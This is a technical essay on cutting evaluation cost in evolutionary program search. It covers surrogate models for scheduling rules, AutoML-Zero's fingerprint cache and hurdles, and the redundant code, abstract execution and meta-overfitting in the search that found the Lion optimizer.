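Suppose there are only three situations, the new rule's list is (1, 2, 3), and two earlier rules have the lists (1, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 1). The new rule's list is at distance 1 from the first and √5, or about 2.2, from the second, so its predicted score is the first rule's score. Rules that always make the same choices get the same list, even if they are written differently.

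The full evaluation simulated a factory with ten machines until it had completed 2,500 jobs, and did this ten times. The score was the average time that jobs spent in the factory, leaving out the first 500. An evaluation took about 0.6 seconds and involved tens of thousands of decisions, so 100 probe situations took little computation by comparison.

Hildebrandt and Branke tested how well each kind of surrogate ranked the next generation of rules. In later generations, the surrogate based on tree distance did only slightly better than a random ordering. Accumulated idle code may be one reason, though the experiment didn't test this. Predictions based on behaviour were much more accurate, especially when the probe situations came from a simulation with the reference rule. Probe situations with random values gave worse predictions, presumably because many would rarely occur in a real factory.

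The search used these predictions to screen children. It removed rules that behaved alike, created n times as many children as the population size of 500, and fully evaluated the 500 with the best predictions. The versions with a surrogate needed up to 80% fewer full evaluations to match the final result of standard genetic programming. Part of this reduction came from removing duplicates, which sped up the search considerably even without a surrogate.

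After 30,000 full evaluations, the average results over 100 runs were:

| Search | Reduction in average job time compared with standard genetic programming |
|---|---|
| Duplicates removed, no surrogate | 10.2 minutes |
| Surrogate, n = 2 | 10.7 minutes |
| Surrogate, n = 5 | 8.5 minutes |
| Surrogate, n = 10 | 7.1 minutes |

Heavier use of the surrogate sped up the search at first but led to worse final results. With n = 10, they were significantly worse than with n = 2 or no surrogate. Hildebrandt and Branke explain that errors in the model can make the search settle too early in a poor part of the space, and they recommend an n of two or three. This failure is milder than the false optimum in the Ackley experiments because every parent here had a true score. The surrogate could discard good rules, but it couldn't make a bad rule look good for long.

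They also replaced the surrogate's predictions with full evaluations to see how well a perfect surrogate would do with n = 2. It did only slightly better than the learned one, so a more accurate model would have helped little at that setting.

### When a surrogate saves time

Suppose a search without a surrogate needs N full evaluations, each costing C, to reach a certain quality. A search with a surrogate considers m × N candidates to reach the same quality. It pays s for each prediction, re-evaluates a share r of the candidates in full, and spends F on fitting. F includes any full evaluations it makes only to get training data. The surrogate saves time if

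F + mN(s + rC) < NC

or, after dividing by NC, if

m(s/C + r) + F/(NC) < 1

The left side of the second formula is the cost relative to a search without a surrogate. Some invented cases show what matters:

| Case | s/C | r | m | F/(NC) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and reliable surrogate | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Surrogate that misleads the search | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 1.07 |
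| Expensive predictions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Training data uses half the budget | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.01 |

The last two rows show the two ways in which a target can take too much computation to approximate. Re-evaluating half the candidates, as in the Ackley tests, also prevents the surrogate from saving more than half the computation unless it leads the search to good candidates sooner, which would bring m below 1. If errors in the surrogate prevent the search from reaching the required quality, no value of m is large enough.

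In the factory experiment, 30,000 evaluations at 0.6 seconds each took 18,000 seconds. Removing duplicates and using the surrogate with n = 2 added 295 seconds, so together they had to save only about 492 evaluations, or 1.6%, to make up for the time they added. If each evaluation had taken a millisecond, all 30,000 would have taken 30 seconds, and the same overhead would have been almost ten times as long. Where a surrogate takes more time than it saves, a designer can still run the programs on smaller tasks or stop evaluating weak candidates early.

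### Predictors for programs since 2025

Comparison by behaviour is still common in scheduling. *PGU-SGP* (2025), on trucks in container terminals, describes nearest-neighbour prediction as simple, efficient and effective, and combines behavioural and textual similarity. Tan and colleagues work on choosing more informative probe situations for the same problem. In *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Programming with Rank-Based Phenotypic Characterisation for Dynamic Multi-Mode Project Scheduling* (2026), Tian, Mei and Zhang apply a rank-based version of the comparison to projects whose conditions change as they proceed.

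Language models can predict results from a program's text, without anyone having to design probe cases. In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict the memory use of ordinary programs, the running time of code for graphics processors, and the accuracy and speed of neural networks. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was above 0.9 on submissions to programming competitions and averaged over 0.5 across 24 programming languages.

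For neural network designs, Akhauri and colleagues report an average of 0.46 on a different measure, Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, this means the model ordered about 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That could be useful for screening, but a correlation over a whole collection doesn't show how well a model distinguishes the few best candidates, and a search may soon produce programs unlike any in the collection. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) concludes that language models need more testing for robustness, calibration and scalability before they can replace established surrogates.

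Since tournaments use only rankings, a surrogate can compare candidates without predicting their scores. *Multi-Objective Coevolution of Prompts and Templates for Circuit Approximation* (2026) describes a model by Teixeira and Pappa that takes two candidates and predicts which is better.

Liu and colleagues' system, Janus, uses a language model to write the surrogate as a short program that predicts scores from knowledge of the subject, such as an equation for network capacity and a threshold for congestion. Janus then fits the program's constants to real results. This approach can reduce the training data needed. In one test, surrogates predicted how many simultaneous senders would overload a network, based on 12 simulations. On eight new networks, the language model's surrogate missed by an average of 0.5 steps on the scale of tested sender numbers, compared with 2.125 for the best conventional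 model. Liu and colleagues chose this example to motivate their method, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

They also give a recent example of a false optimum, from a search for brighter versions of a fluorescent protein. They trained a surrogate on proteins close to the natural one and left it unchanged. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

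Janus therefore keeps revising its surrogates during the search. It favors those that rank the best candidates near the top, even if their average error is larger, and reduces a surrogate's influence when candidates selected with it perform badly. A candidate can become a parent only after a real evaluation. On five engineering and scientific tasks, Janus needed on average 59.1% fewer real evaluations to achieve 99% of the improvement that a search without surrogates reached. By the break-even formula, it saves time if writing, fitting and running the surrogates takes less time than 59.1% of that search's evaluations. This condition should be easy to meet when an evaluation takes four days, but not when it takes 0.7 milliseconds.

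*Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) relies more heavily on predictions. A language model proposes neural network designs, and a surrogate trained on earlier designs predicts their performance. For several rounds of breeding, the system uses these predictions to choose which designs survive and become parents. It then trains a selection of the designs and adds the measured results to the surrogate's data. This saves more training, but prediction errors can build up before measurements correct them.

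## AutoML-Zero: learning algorithms evolved on small tasks

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) at Google tested whether evolution could build complete machine-learning algorithms from basic mathematics, without parts designed by experts. They reduced the computation needed for evaluation by using small tasks and early stopping instead of a surrogate. They wanted a program that could learn a new task from examples, so one that only stored the answers to the search tasks was no use. The best programs did transfer to larger tasks, but some had fitted features of the small ones.

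### Setup, Predict and Learn

Each program has three parts, which share a memory of numbers, vectors and matrices:

- Setup runs once and fills in starting values.
- Predict reads an example and writes a prediction.
- Learn sees the right answer and can change the memory.

During training, the computer alternates between Predict and Learn. It then runs Predict alone on separate validation examples and measures its accuracy. A program's fitness is its median accuracy over the search tasks.

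The language has 65 operations, all of a kind that people typically learn by the end of high school. It has no derivatives, so evolution has to produce a way to calculate changes to the weights, the numbers a model learns from examples.

Populations start with empty programs. In each cycle, the search holds a tournament among ten programs, copies the winner, usually mutates the copy, and removes the oldest program in the population. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, randomises a whole part of the program, or changes one argument of one instruction. Crossover didn't help in preliminary tests.

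Real and colleagues also limited bloat. They made removing an instruction twice as likely as inserting one, and capped each program's three parts at 21, 21 and 45 instructions in the main experiments. They also stopped any program that ran more than four times as long as a plain neural network.

### How rare good programs are

Real and colleagues measured the difficulty of the search by generating programs at random. In linear regression, where the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, only one program in 10^7 beat a hand-written method, even though they had made the test easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing each part of the program to its length in a known solution. On other tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10^12.

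Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer. In a blog post, Real and Liang (2020) say evolution can be tens of thousands of times faster than random search. Evolution still needs a huge number of evaluations. In their entry for the Humies, a competition for evolved results that rival human work, the researchers say a single experiment evaluated a trillion programs.

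A trillion evaluations would take one processor 1.9 million years at one minute per program. AutoML-Zero evaluated up to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, and at that rate one core would finish in about three years. The largest experiments used 10,000 cores.

### Shrinking the images

In each search task, a program had to learn to tell apart two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The researchers multiplied each photograph's 3,072 numbers by a random matrix to get between 8 and 256 features, each a mixture of the original numbers. The matrices in a program's memory are as wide as the input, so multiplying a matrix by a vector takes 9.4 million multiplications with all 3,072 numbers but only 256 with 16 features.

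Ten classes form 45 pairs. The search used 36 of them, and the researchers kept nine for choosing among the finished programs. In the main experiments, half the processes searched on handwritten digits instead of photographs. A smaller comparison, with 30 runs per setting, supported this mixture:

| Search tasks | Average best accuracy on unseen photograph tasks | Runs that beat a plain neural network |
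|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 72.4% | 13% |
| Half photographs, half digits | 72.9% | 27% |
| Digits only | 72.0% | 0% |

The differences in accuracy are small relative to their uncertainty, but digits alone were clearly a poor proxy for photographs if the aim was to beat the neural network.

### Recognising a program by its predictions

Many mutations leave a program's behaviour unchanged. To avoid evaluating such programs again, AutoML-Zero first runs each child for 10 training steps and 10 validation steps, always on the same examples. It truncates the 20 predictions and combines them into one number, the fingerprint. If that number is already in a cache of 100,000 fingerprints, the child gets the stored score. This made the search four times as fast.

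In the simplified example below, x is the input, y the right answer, p the prediction and w the weight. Every memory slot starts at zero.

| Part | Instruction | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | rate = 0.1 | yes | yes |
| Predict | p = w × x | yes | yes |
| Predict | p = p + z | no | yes |
| Learn | e = y − p | yes | yes |
| Learn | w = w + rate × e × x | yes | yes |
| Learn | t = sin(e) | no | yes |

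Nothing reads t, and z is always zero, so both extra lines in program B are non-effective. A static check of connections would find the sine but keep p = p + z. The fingerprint is blind to both. With two training examples (x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4) and two validation examples, the predictions are:

| Program | x = 1, training | x = 2, training | x = 3, validation | x = 1, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
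| A | 0 | 0.4 | 2.76 | 0.92 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 2.76 | 0.92 |
| A with rate = 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 5.04 | 1.68 |

Programs A and B get the same fingerprint, so the search evaluates only one of them. It keeps both in the population because they may behave differently after further mutation. For example, a mutation that adds z = z + rate × e to Learn would let program B learn a constant offset, as in y = 2x + 1, but would have no effect in program A.

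Some other program searches discard the duplicate. *EcoSearch* (2024) describes this for searches that build programs from smaller pieces, starting with the simplest. If two pieces can fill the same place in a program and give the same outputs on every example, the search can drop the more complex one without losing any solution, because the other can always replace it. A search that mutates its programs could lose solutions this way. Like Langdon's incremental evaluation of trees, the cache therefore saves much of the time idle code would waste but leaves the code in the population.

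The fingerprint needs to include validation steps. In the best program that AutoML-Zero found, Predict ends by copying in the running total of all past weights. Learn overwrites this copy before the next prediction during training, so the copy doesn't affect training predictions. Learn no longer runs during validation, so the program predicts with the total. Removing this feature lowered accuracy by 4.11%, more than removing any other. A fingerprint based only on training predictions would have treated the copying line as idle.

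### Functional hashing after AutoML-Zero

Gillard, Jonany and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning*, extended fingerprinting to neural network designs and to algorithms that learn by trial and error. In every experiment with the cache, more than half the candidates were repeats. The saving follows from a simple formula:

relative cost = n/N + (1 − h)

Here n is the number of examples in the fingerprint, N is the number in a full evaluation, and h is the share of candidates whose score is already in the cache. With n = 20 and N = 10,000, the search runs twice as fast when h is 50%, four times as fast at 75%, and almost ten times as fast at 90%. Gillard and colleagues measured speedups of two to ten times.

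All four original researchers were on this team. The later paper says the 2020 work didn't control for overfitting, so it couldn't show that the cache caused its better final results. This criticism seems a little harsh, since the 2020 supplement reports accuracy on unseen tasks. In the new experiments, the cache gave equal or better results on unseen data.

Two programs that behave differently can still get the same fingerprint. Gillard and colleagues provoked such collisions by rounding the values in the fingerprint more coarsely, using a catalogue of about 400,000 neural network designs with known results:

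| Bits of precision | Average number of designs per fingerprint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,292 |
| 3 | 81 |
| 5 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 1.003 |

The search got noticeably worse only when the fingerprints were very imprecise. It recovered when each cache entry had a 10% chance of being deleted after each use, so a wrong score lasted about ten uses on average. Too much precision also does harm, because rounding errors can then give equivalent programs different fingerprints.

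Noise is a harder problem for the cache. Suppose a program's true accuracy is 70% but a lucky evaluation gives 76%. An identical child would normally get a fresh measurement, probably closer to 70%, but with a cache every identical descendant inherits the 76% and wins tournaments it should lose. The cache still helped on the trial-and-error learning tasks, where scores were very noisy. Gillard and colleagues also tried averaging repeated evaluations of equivalent programs, which gives up some speed for accuracy, and preliminary results were better.

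The cache doesn't alter the course of evolution if evaluations are exact and run one at a time, and there are no cache collisions. It does alter a parallel search, because a program with a stored score joins the population sooner, as the fast programs did in Sambo and colleagues' race.

Some recent systems compare programs more crudely. *From Search to Signal* (2026) describes a search that looks up past evaluations by the exact text of a response, so one extra space makes a program count as new. The search also rejects a program if its fitness is close to that of one it has already kept. This removes duplicates but can also remove a program that fails on different cases.

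### Dropping weak candidates early

AutoML-Zero also saved compute by using hurdles, minimum accuracies that a program had to reach partway through its evaluation to continue. The search set the hurdle at the 75th percentile of the distinct accuracies in the population, so it rose as the programs improved. Real and colleagues report that hurdles raised throughput another fivefold.

*Primer* (2021), a search for better language-model designs, used four hurdles, each of which half the remaining designs passed. The hurdles were spaced so that every stage of training took up the same share of the total:

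| Training time | Share of designs that train this long | Average time per design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 813 seconds | 100% | 813 seconds |
| 813 to 2,439 | 50% | 813 |
| 2,439 to 5,690 | 25% | 813 |
| 5,690 to 12,194 | 12.5% | 813 |
| 12,194 to 25,200 | 6.25% | 813 |

The average design trained for about 68 minutes instead of seven hours, a 6.2-fold reduction. A fifth hurdle would have placed the first hurdle at less than ten minutes of training, when results were too noisy to be useful.

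A hurdle is a proxy, since it uses early performance to predict final performance. *AutoLR* (2020), on evolving schedules for the learning rate (the size of the steps by which a model adjusts its weights), gives a possible example of the risk of relying on such a proxy. One schedule initially seemed to have won only because its shape got it past the early-stopping check. Another behaved erratically after epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but its training during the search always ended at epoch 20, so the erratic part never affected its score.

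Early stopping remains common. *DualEvolve* (2026), on recommendation systems, trains candidates briefly, gives only the best of each batch a longer evaluation, and keeps some promising candidates that were not selected as starting points. *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (Claret, Gygax and colleagues, 2026) applies early stopping to whole runs of a method that evolves neural networks, ending a run if its fitness is still low after three generations. In 180 new runs, this rule cut computation by 41.6% and kept over 90% of the successful runs.

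### Programs that fitted the search tasks

Real and colleagues tested the effect of using too few search tasks, with a small neural network generating the correct answers. With one task, evolution produced a program that contained the network's exact formula and weights. The program scored well without learning anything, and it would have failed on a network with different weights. With many tasks, such as 100, each with different weights, evolution produced code that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks.

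The median score helps here because a program that has the right weights for one task in a hundred and fails on the rest scores almost as low as one that fails on all of them. According to Real and Liang, the first programs to appear in the photograph experiments were also linear models with fixed weights, and programs that learned their weights came later.

A subtler misfit was that some programs calculated the learning rate, a hyperparameter (a setting that training doesn't adjust), as the length of a vector, because this happened to give a good value on the search tasks. But a vector's length usually depends on how many numbers it contains. If each number is typically about 1 in size, the length is about 4 with 16 features and 55 with 3,072, so the learning rate would be almost 14 times as large on full-size images.

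Real and colleagues call this hyperparameter coupling and report that it could make performance drop dramatically on new data. Tuning the program's constants couldn't fix it, because an expression set the rate. The researchers had to read the code to find that expression, replace it with a constant and tune the constant. This restored the performance, so the rest of the program was sound.

Adapting to the search tasks can also be useful. When Real and colleagues cut training from 100 epochs to 10, programs that shrank their learning rate over time, a sensible way to learn quickly, evolved in all 30 runs, compared with three of 30 under longer training. With ten classes, 24 of 30 runs produced a learning rate calculated from the average of the weights, compared with none with two classes. The researchers count this as an adaptation but don't know why it helps. It has the same form as a coupled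 hyperparameter, so I would want to see it work on larger images before calling it an improvement.

### Results on full-size images

The main photograph experiment produced 20 candidates, one per run. On the nine unseen pairs of classes, 13 of them beat a two-layer neural network that the researchers had designed by hand. They then tested the best candidate on full-size images from CIFAR-10 and three other collections:

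| Images | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| Reduced ImageNet photographs | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

This is good evidence that small tasks can lead to a program that works on large ones. The researchers gave the hand-designed models as much computation for tuning as they had used to find and tune the evolved program, and they used the CIFAR-10 test images only for this final comparison. But they also retuned the program's constants for full-size images, so the result shows only that its structure transferred. The hand-designed models were also modest competition. The language can't express convolution, a standard technique in image recognition, and Real and Liang acknowledge that the system hadn't yet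 produced any fundamentally new algorithm.

### Reading the best program

The raw version of the best program has 26 instructions. A static check removed nine, including all four in Setup, leaving 17. The nine included a short chain in which one line calculated a cosine, another added it to a number, and a third overwrote the sum before anything used it.

The researchers simplified the rest by deleting sections, retuning the constants and measuring the accuracy again. Four of the six sections they tested mattered, and the other two made no significant difference. They also removed a line that took the sine of the prediction error. The sine of 0.5 is 0.48, so this line changed the output slightly but hardly affected accuracy. A static check would not remove such a line, and deleting it would change the program's fingerprint.

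The readable version has 16 instructions. One of them sets a constant, 0.0018, where the raw program calculated a number from the spread of its weights. This looks like another repair of a coupled hyperparameter.

For the experiments on short training, few examples and ten classes, Real and colleagues started from a neural network with 14 instructions. The three evolved programs they print in full have 39, 27 and 52. Before selection, each insertion or removal shortened a program by an average of a third of an instruction, so selection must have favoured longer programs. Some of the extra code was useful, such as the single line that shrinks the learning rate, and some may have spread because it made harmful mutations less likely to hit an essential line. Three programs are too few to show how common redundant code was. Google's later search for the Lion optimizer measured redundancy in its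 own programs directly.

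## The Lion optimizer: redundant statements and overfitting to small tasks

An optimizer is the rule for changing a neural network's weights at each training step. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved one called Lion. Three of them had worked on AutoML-Zero, and they again searched on small tasks, but this time they wanted a program that would improve the training of very large models. They measured both redundant code and overfitting, so their results also bear on whether one causes the other.

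### One statement at a time

The search started from AdamW, the usual optimizer for large models. AdamW uses the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error changes with each weight. For every weight, it stores running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient to get the size of the change to the weight. It also shrinks each weight slightly at every step, which is called weight decay.

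Written in the search's language, AdamW has nine statements. A mutation makes one of three changes:

- It inserts a random statement at a random place.
- It deletes a random statement.
- It replaces one argument of a random statement with another variable or constant.

The search kept a population of 1,000 programs and chose parents through tournaments of two. As in AutoML-Zero, it removed the oldest program in each cycle. Programs could be any length, and length did not affect the score.

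The language had about 45 mathematical functions. With five variables and two arguments per statement, it allowed roughly 3 × 10^27 programs of AdamW's length, not counting the choice of constants. Good programs are so rare that when Chen and colleagues tried more than two million random ones on a low-compute task, the best was still much worse than AdamW. They also ran an evolutionary search that could change only AdamW's constants, with four times the computation of a normal search. The normal search still found better programs, so its gains came from more than tuning constants.

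The search scored each program by using it to train a tiny model. For images, the model was a three-layer network trained for 30,000 steps on a tenth of ImageNet, with the photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. For language, it was a two-layer network trained for 20,000 steps. Training either model took up to 20 minutes on one TPU V2, a Google chip for machine learning. The target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger and took days on 512 chips of a newer type.

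### Redundant statements as stepping stones

Across five runs of 300,000 programs each, the share of redundant statements reached 69.8 ± 1.9% by the end. Chen and colleagues count a statement as redundant if the outputs don't depend on it, so the figure covers only structurally non-effective code. Including semantically non-effective code would raise it.

They allowed redundant statements on purpose. A mutation can change only one statement, and some improvements need several changes that do nothing until the last one is in place. For example, three mutations could make AdamW move every weight by the same amount, where m is the average gradient and v the average squared gradient:

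| Mutation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Insert a = m × m | none, because no other statement reads a |
| Insert b = √a | none, because no other statement reads b |
| Change update = m / √v to update = m / b | every update becomes +1 or −1 |

If the search deleted redundant statements from its population, the first insertion would disappear before the second could use it.

This reason is sensible, but Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison search without redundant statements. The language also had a sign function, which gives +1 or −1 directly, so one insertion could have produced the same result. Gillard and colleagues tested a related rule that keeps mutating a child until it behaves differently from its parent. In their experiments this either helped or made no difference, so a search doesn't always need to keep children that differ from their parents only in idle code. But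 a child could still pick up idle lines before its behaviour changed, so the experiments don't show whether those lines are useful.

The runs also don't show why redundancy rose so high. Protection and drift both predict it.

### Abstract execution

Chen and colleagues used a method they call abstract execution to find redundant statements and duplicate programs before training anything. It goes through each program one statement at a time, with simple labels in place of the actual numbers. They use different labels depending on what they want to check.

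Each label gives a variable's type and shape, such as a single number or a 96 × 96 array, so that the search can find errors. If a statement combines incompatible shapes, the search rejects the child program and mutates the parent again until it gets a valid one. In early experiments without this check, invalid programs overwhelmed the search.

To find redundant statements, each label lists the lines that a variable's value depends on. Here is a short invented program whose only output is the update:

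| Line | Statement | Lines the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = sign(v) | 1 |
| 2 | m = 0.1 × g + 0.9 × v | 2 |
| 3 | a = m × m | 2, 3 |
| 4 | b = cos(a) | 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | update = sign(m) | 2, 5 |

The update depends only on lines 2 and 5, so the computer can skip the other three. Working backwards from the output, as in the static check for the five-line program, gives the same answer.

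To find duplicate programs, the method labels each value with a hash, a number that identifies how the program computed it. Every input and function has its own hash, and the method combines these at each statement. Programs that compute their outputs in the same way get the same hash, however many redundant statements they contain, so the search can reuse the earlier program's score.

Computing the hash requires no training examples, unlike AutoML-Zero's fingerprint, and takes almost no time. But the hash can fail to match programs that reach the same result by different operations. Based on Chen and colleagues' description, m × m and square(m) would get different values.

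### What the cache saved

Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained with only about 20,000 to 30,000 of them. The cache supplied scores for the rest, with a hit rate of 89.1 ± 0.6%.

These numbers fit the computing time. A search used 100 chips for about 72 hours, or 7,200 chip-hours, enough for 21,600 20-minute evaluations. If it ran 30,000 evaluations, they took 14.4 minutes on average.

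Without the cache, a search of the same size would have needed about ten times as many evaluations. Evaluating programs on a target task 10,000 times larger would have been far worse, assuming that time grows in proportion to the size of the task:

| Search | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|
| Small tasks with the cache | 3 days |
| Small tasks without the cache | 30 days |
| Target task with the cache | 82 years |
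| Target task without the cache | 820 years |

Chen and colleagues ran five searches, then another round that started from the best program so far. They estimated that the full project used about 3,000 chip-days, equal to ten searches of 300 chip-days each.

As with Langdon's incremental evaluation, much of the cache's benefit probably came from bloat. When 70% of a program's statements are redundant, 70% of deletions and alterations produce a duplicate. Many insertions do too, because no other statement reads the new result.

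### What redundant statements would have added

The search didn't execute redundant statements. Executing them would have slowed only the weight update, and most of each training step is spent running the model on a batch of examples and calculating the gradient.

By a rough count, the small image model uses about 5,000 arithmetic operations per weight in each step. A simple optimizer statement needs one or a few operations per weight, so 30 extra statements would add around 1% to the arithmetic. They could add more than that to the running time, because the chip may have to fetch and store a full array of numbers for each statement.

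Measured times give a better idea of the possible range. Chen and colleagues report that Lion usually ran 2–15% faster than AdamW and Adafactor, a variant that uses less memory. The saving can't be larger than the optimizer's share of the time, so this share must have been at least a few percent in some cases. If 69.8% of statements are redundant, running all of them makes the program 3.3 times as long. The formula for the effect of bloat on evaluation time, 1 + s(g − 1), then gives:

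| Optimizer's share of the time without redundant code | Extra time with redundant code |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 15% | 35% |

An extra 12% would lengthen a 72-hour search by about nine hours, while losing the cache would lengthen it by 27 days. Even 12% may be too high, since some redundant statements work on single numbers instead of arrays. Many compilers also remove calculations whose results are never used.

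Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, timed 100 steps on models of 30 million to one billion weights. They also found that every optimizer took about the same time except SOAP, which does slow calculations on whole matrices. So the kind of operation can affect the time per step more than the number of statements does.

### Better scores on small tasks, worse on larger ones

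Chen and colleagues checked their searches against meta-validation tasks, which used larger models and more training steps. The best score on the small tasks often kept rising after the result on a larger task had begun to get worse. They call this meta-overfitting.

"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" describes two runs in detail, using a meta-validation task about 500 times larger than the search task. One run began to meta-overfit after about 15% of the search and the other after about 90%, and the later one reached a better result on the larger task. Across 50 runs, half overfitted early, while the rest were spread over a long tail of later times. Runs that overfitted later tended to find programs that worked better on the larger task.

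A run that improves on the large task for longer has more time to reach a good result, so late overfitting may just be a sign of a successful run. Delaying overfitting by other means wouldn't necessarily produce better programs.

A search can't practically use the larger task as its fitness function, because each evaluation would take 500 times as much computation as one on the smaller task, or about seven chip-days. At that rate, 43 evaluations would use as much computation as an entire search.

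The choice of small task can push the search towards useful features as well as harmful ones. With less training data, evolution was more likely to produce optimizers with better regularisation, meaning they did more to stop the model from fitting noise. One adjusted the weight decay according to how closely the weights aligned with the gradient. Shorter searches tended to find simple variants of AdamW, including some that people had already designed by hand.

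Redundancy and meta-overfitting both appeared in these runs, but the paper doesn't show that redundancy caused the overfitting. Removing statements that don't affect an overfitted program's outputs would leave it training every model exactly as before, so those statements can't directly make it worse on larger tasks. Redundancy could still contribute indirectly, by helping the search reach programs that fit the small task too closely. Testing this would require comparing when overfitting begins in runs with and without redundant statements, and Chen and colleagues report no such comparison.

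### Choosing programs in stages

To find programs that would work beyond the small tasks, Chen and colleagues used what they call funnel selection:

1. Collect programs that score well on the original task.
2. Test them on a task ten times larger.
3. Test the ones that beat the baseline on a task 100 times larger.

Suppose 100 programs enter the funnel, the original task takes 20 minutes, and ten programs pass the test on the tenfold task. The two larger tasks then take about 14 chip-days each, or 28 in total. Running all 100 programs on the largest task would take 139 chip-days.

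Like the hurdles in AutoML-Zero, the funnel can discard a program that would have done well later. It can also favour programs that happen to suit the larger test tasks. That risk is smaller than in the main search because far fewer programs compete at this stage. A target task 10,000 times larger than the original is still 100 times larger than the last task in this example, so the funnel only narrows the gap.

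The small tasks also differed from many of the target tasks in batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. The search used batches of 64. In a later test on a larger image model, Lion worked best with batches of 4,096, compared with 256 for AdamW. Chen and colleagues say Lion is probably no better than AdamW with batches smaller than 64. The fitness function therefore didn't measure performance at the batch sizes where Lion would later have its greatest advantage.

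### From the raw program to Lion

The raw program that became Lion has 21 statements. In the table, g is the gradient, w the weights and lr the learning rate. The variables m and v carry information from one training step to the next. The function interp(x, y, k) returns (1 − k) × x + k × y. Some names are shorter than in the original, and the constants are rounded.

| Line | Raw statement | What happened to it |
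|---|---|---|
| 1 | g = clip(g, lr) | removed after tests |
| 2 | m = clip(m, lr) | removed automatically |
| 3 | a = √0.627 | removed automatically |
| 4 | b = sign(v) | removed automatically |
| 5 | b = v − v | removed automatically |
| 6 | g = arcsin(g) | removed after tests |
| 7 | m = interp(g, v, 0.9) | kept |
| 8 | c = m × m | became part of sign |
| 9 | v = interp(g, m, 1.109) | rewritten |
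| 10 | a = tanh(a) | removed automatically |
| 11 | lr = lr × 0.000217 | became an adjustable setting |
| 12 | update = m × lr | kept, in a different order |
| 13 | c = √c | became part of sign |
| 14 | update = update / c | became part of sign |
| 15 | wd = lr × 0.460 | became adjustable weight decay |
| 16 | c = square(c) | removed automatically |
| 17 | wd = wd × w | kept, in a different order |
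| 18 | m = cosh(update) | removed by hand |
| 19 | lr = tan(1.457) | removed automatically |
| 20 | update = update + wd | kept |
| 21 | lr = cos(a) | removed automatically |

Abstract execution removes eight statements, or 38% of the program, well below the average of 70% at the end of the searches. Four of the eight work only on single numbers, so they would have taken almost no time to run.

Abstract execution classifies line 18 as useful because the program returns m and saves it for the next training step. But the next step overwrites m before using it. Detecting this redundancy requires examining two consecutive steps, and the automatic check covers only one.

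The clip and arcsine in lines 1 and 6 do affect the output, so removing them required tests. Clip scales down the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit, which here is the current value of the learning-rate schedule. If that limit is about 1 and the model has half a million weights, a typical entry in the clipped gradient is at most about 0.0014. The arcsine of a number that small differs from it by less than one part in a million. Clipping can have a larger effect because it limits how much one unusually large gradient contributes to the running average. Chen and colleagues removed both lines and saw no loss of quality.

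They also mention that evolution could do this tidying if insertions were switched off, so that mutations could only delete or alter statements. Unlike a length penalty, either approach leaves size out of the fitness until the search has found a good program.

Lines 8, 13 and 14 together divide m by √(m²), which leaves only the sign of m. If m is −0.03, the result is −0.03 / 0.03 = −1. Replacing these lines with the sign function shortens the program without changing the rule.

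The change to line 9 was a bigger simplification. Substituting line 7 into line 9 gives a single running average of the gradient, so Lion doesn't need to store m and v separately. Chen and colleagues give the average's decay factor as about 0.99, which is exact if the constants in the two lines are 0.9 and 1.1. With the raw program's constants, the factor is 0.998, so the raw program averages over roughly 560 steps, compared with 100 for Lion.

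The finished optimizer makes three calculations, where λ sets the strength of weight decay:

c = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

w = w − lr × (sign(c) + λ × w)

m = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

Suppose the stored average m is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.5. Then c is −0.032, so Lion increases the weight by the learning rate, apart from weight decay. m falls only to 0.0148, because the new gradient counts a tenth as much in m as in c. In tests with image and language models, using the same factor for c and m gave worse results.

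### Lion against other optimizers

Chen and colleagues report Lion's clearest gains on images. A medium-sized image model reached 77.44% accuracy on ImageNet with Lion and 75.48% with AdamW, and some larger models needed up to five times less computation in their first stage of training with Lion. Lion also stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. The image results are good evidence that an optimizer found on tiny tasks can work at a much larger scale. But Lion's advantage shrank when the training images had been altered in many ways to add variety, and models trained with Lion on a very large language dataset didn't predict text better than those trained with Adafactor.

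Independent tests on language models are less favourable to Lion. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned each of 11 optimizers separately. On models of 130 to 520 million weights, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW at reaching the same loss (a measure of prediction error), and was sometimes faster. Its disadvantage grew with model size. Separate tuning mattered because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

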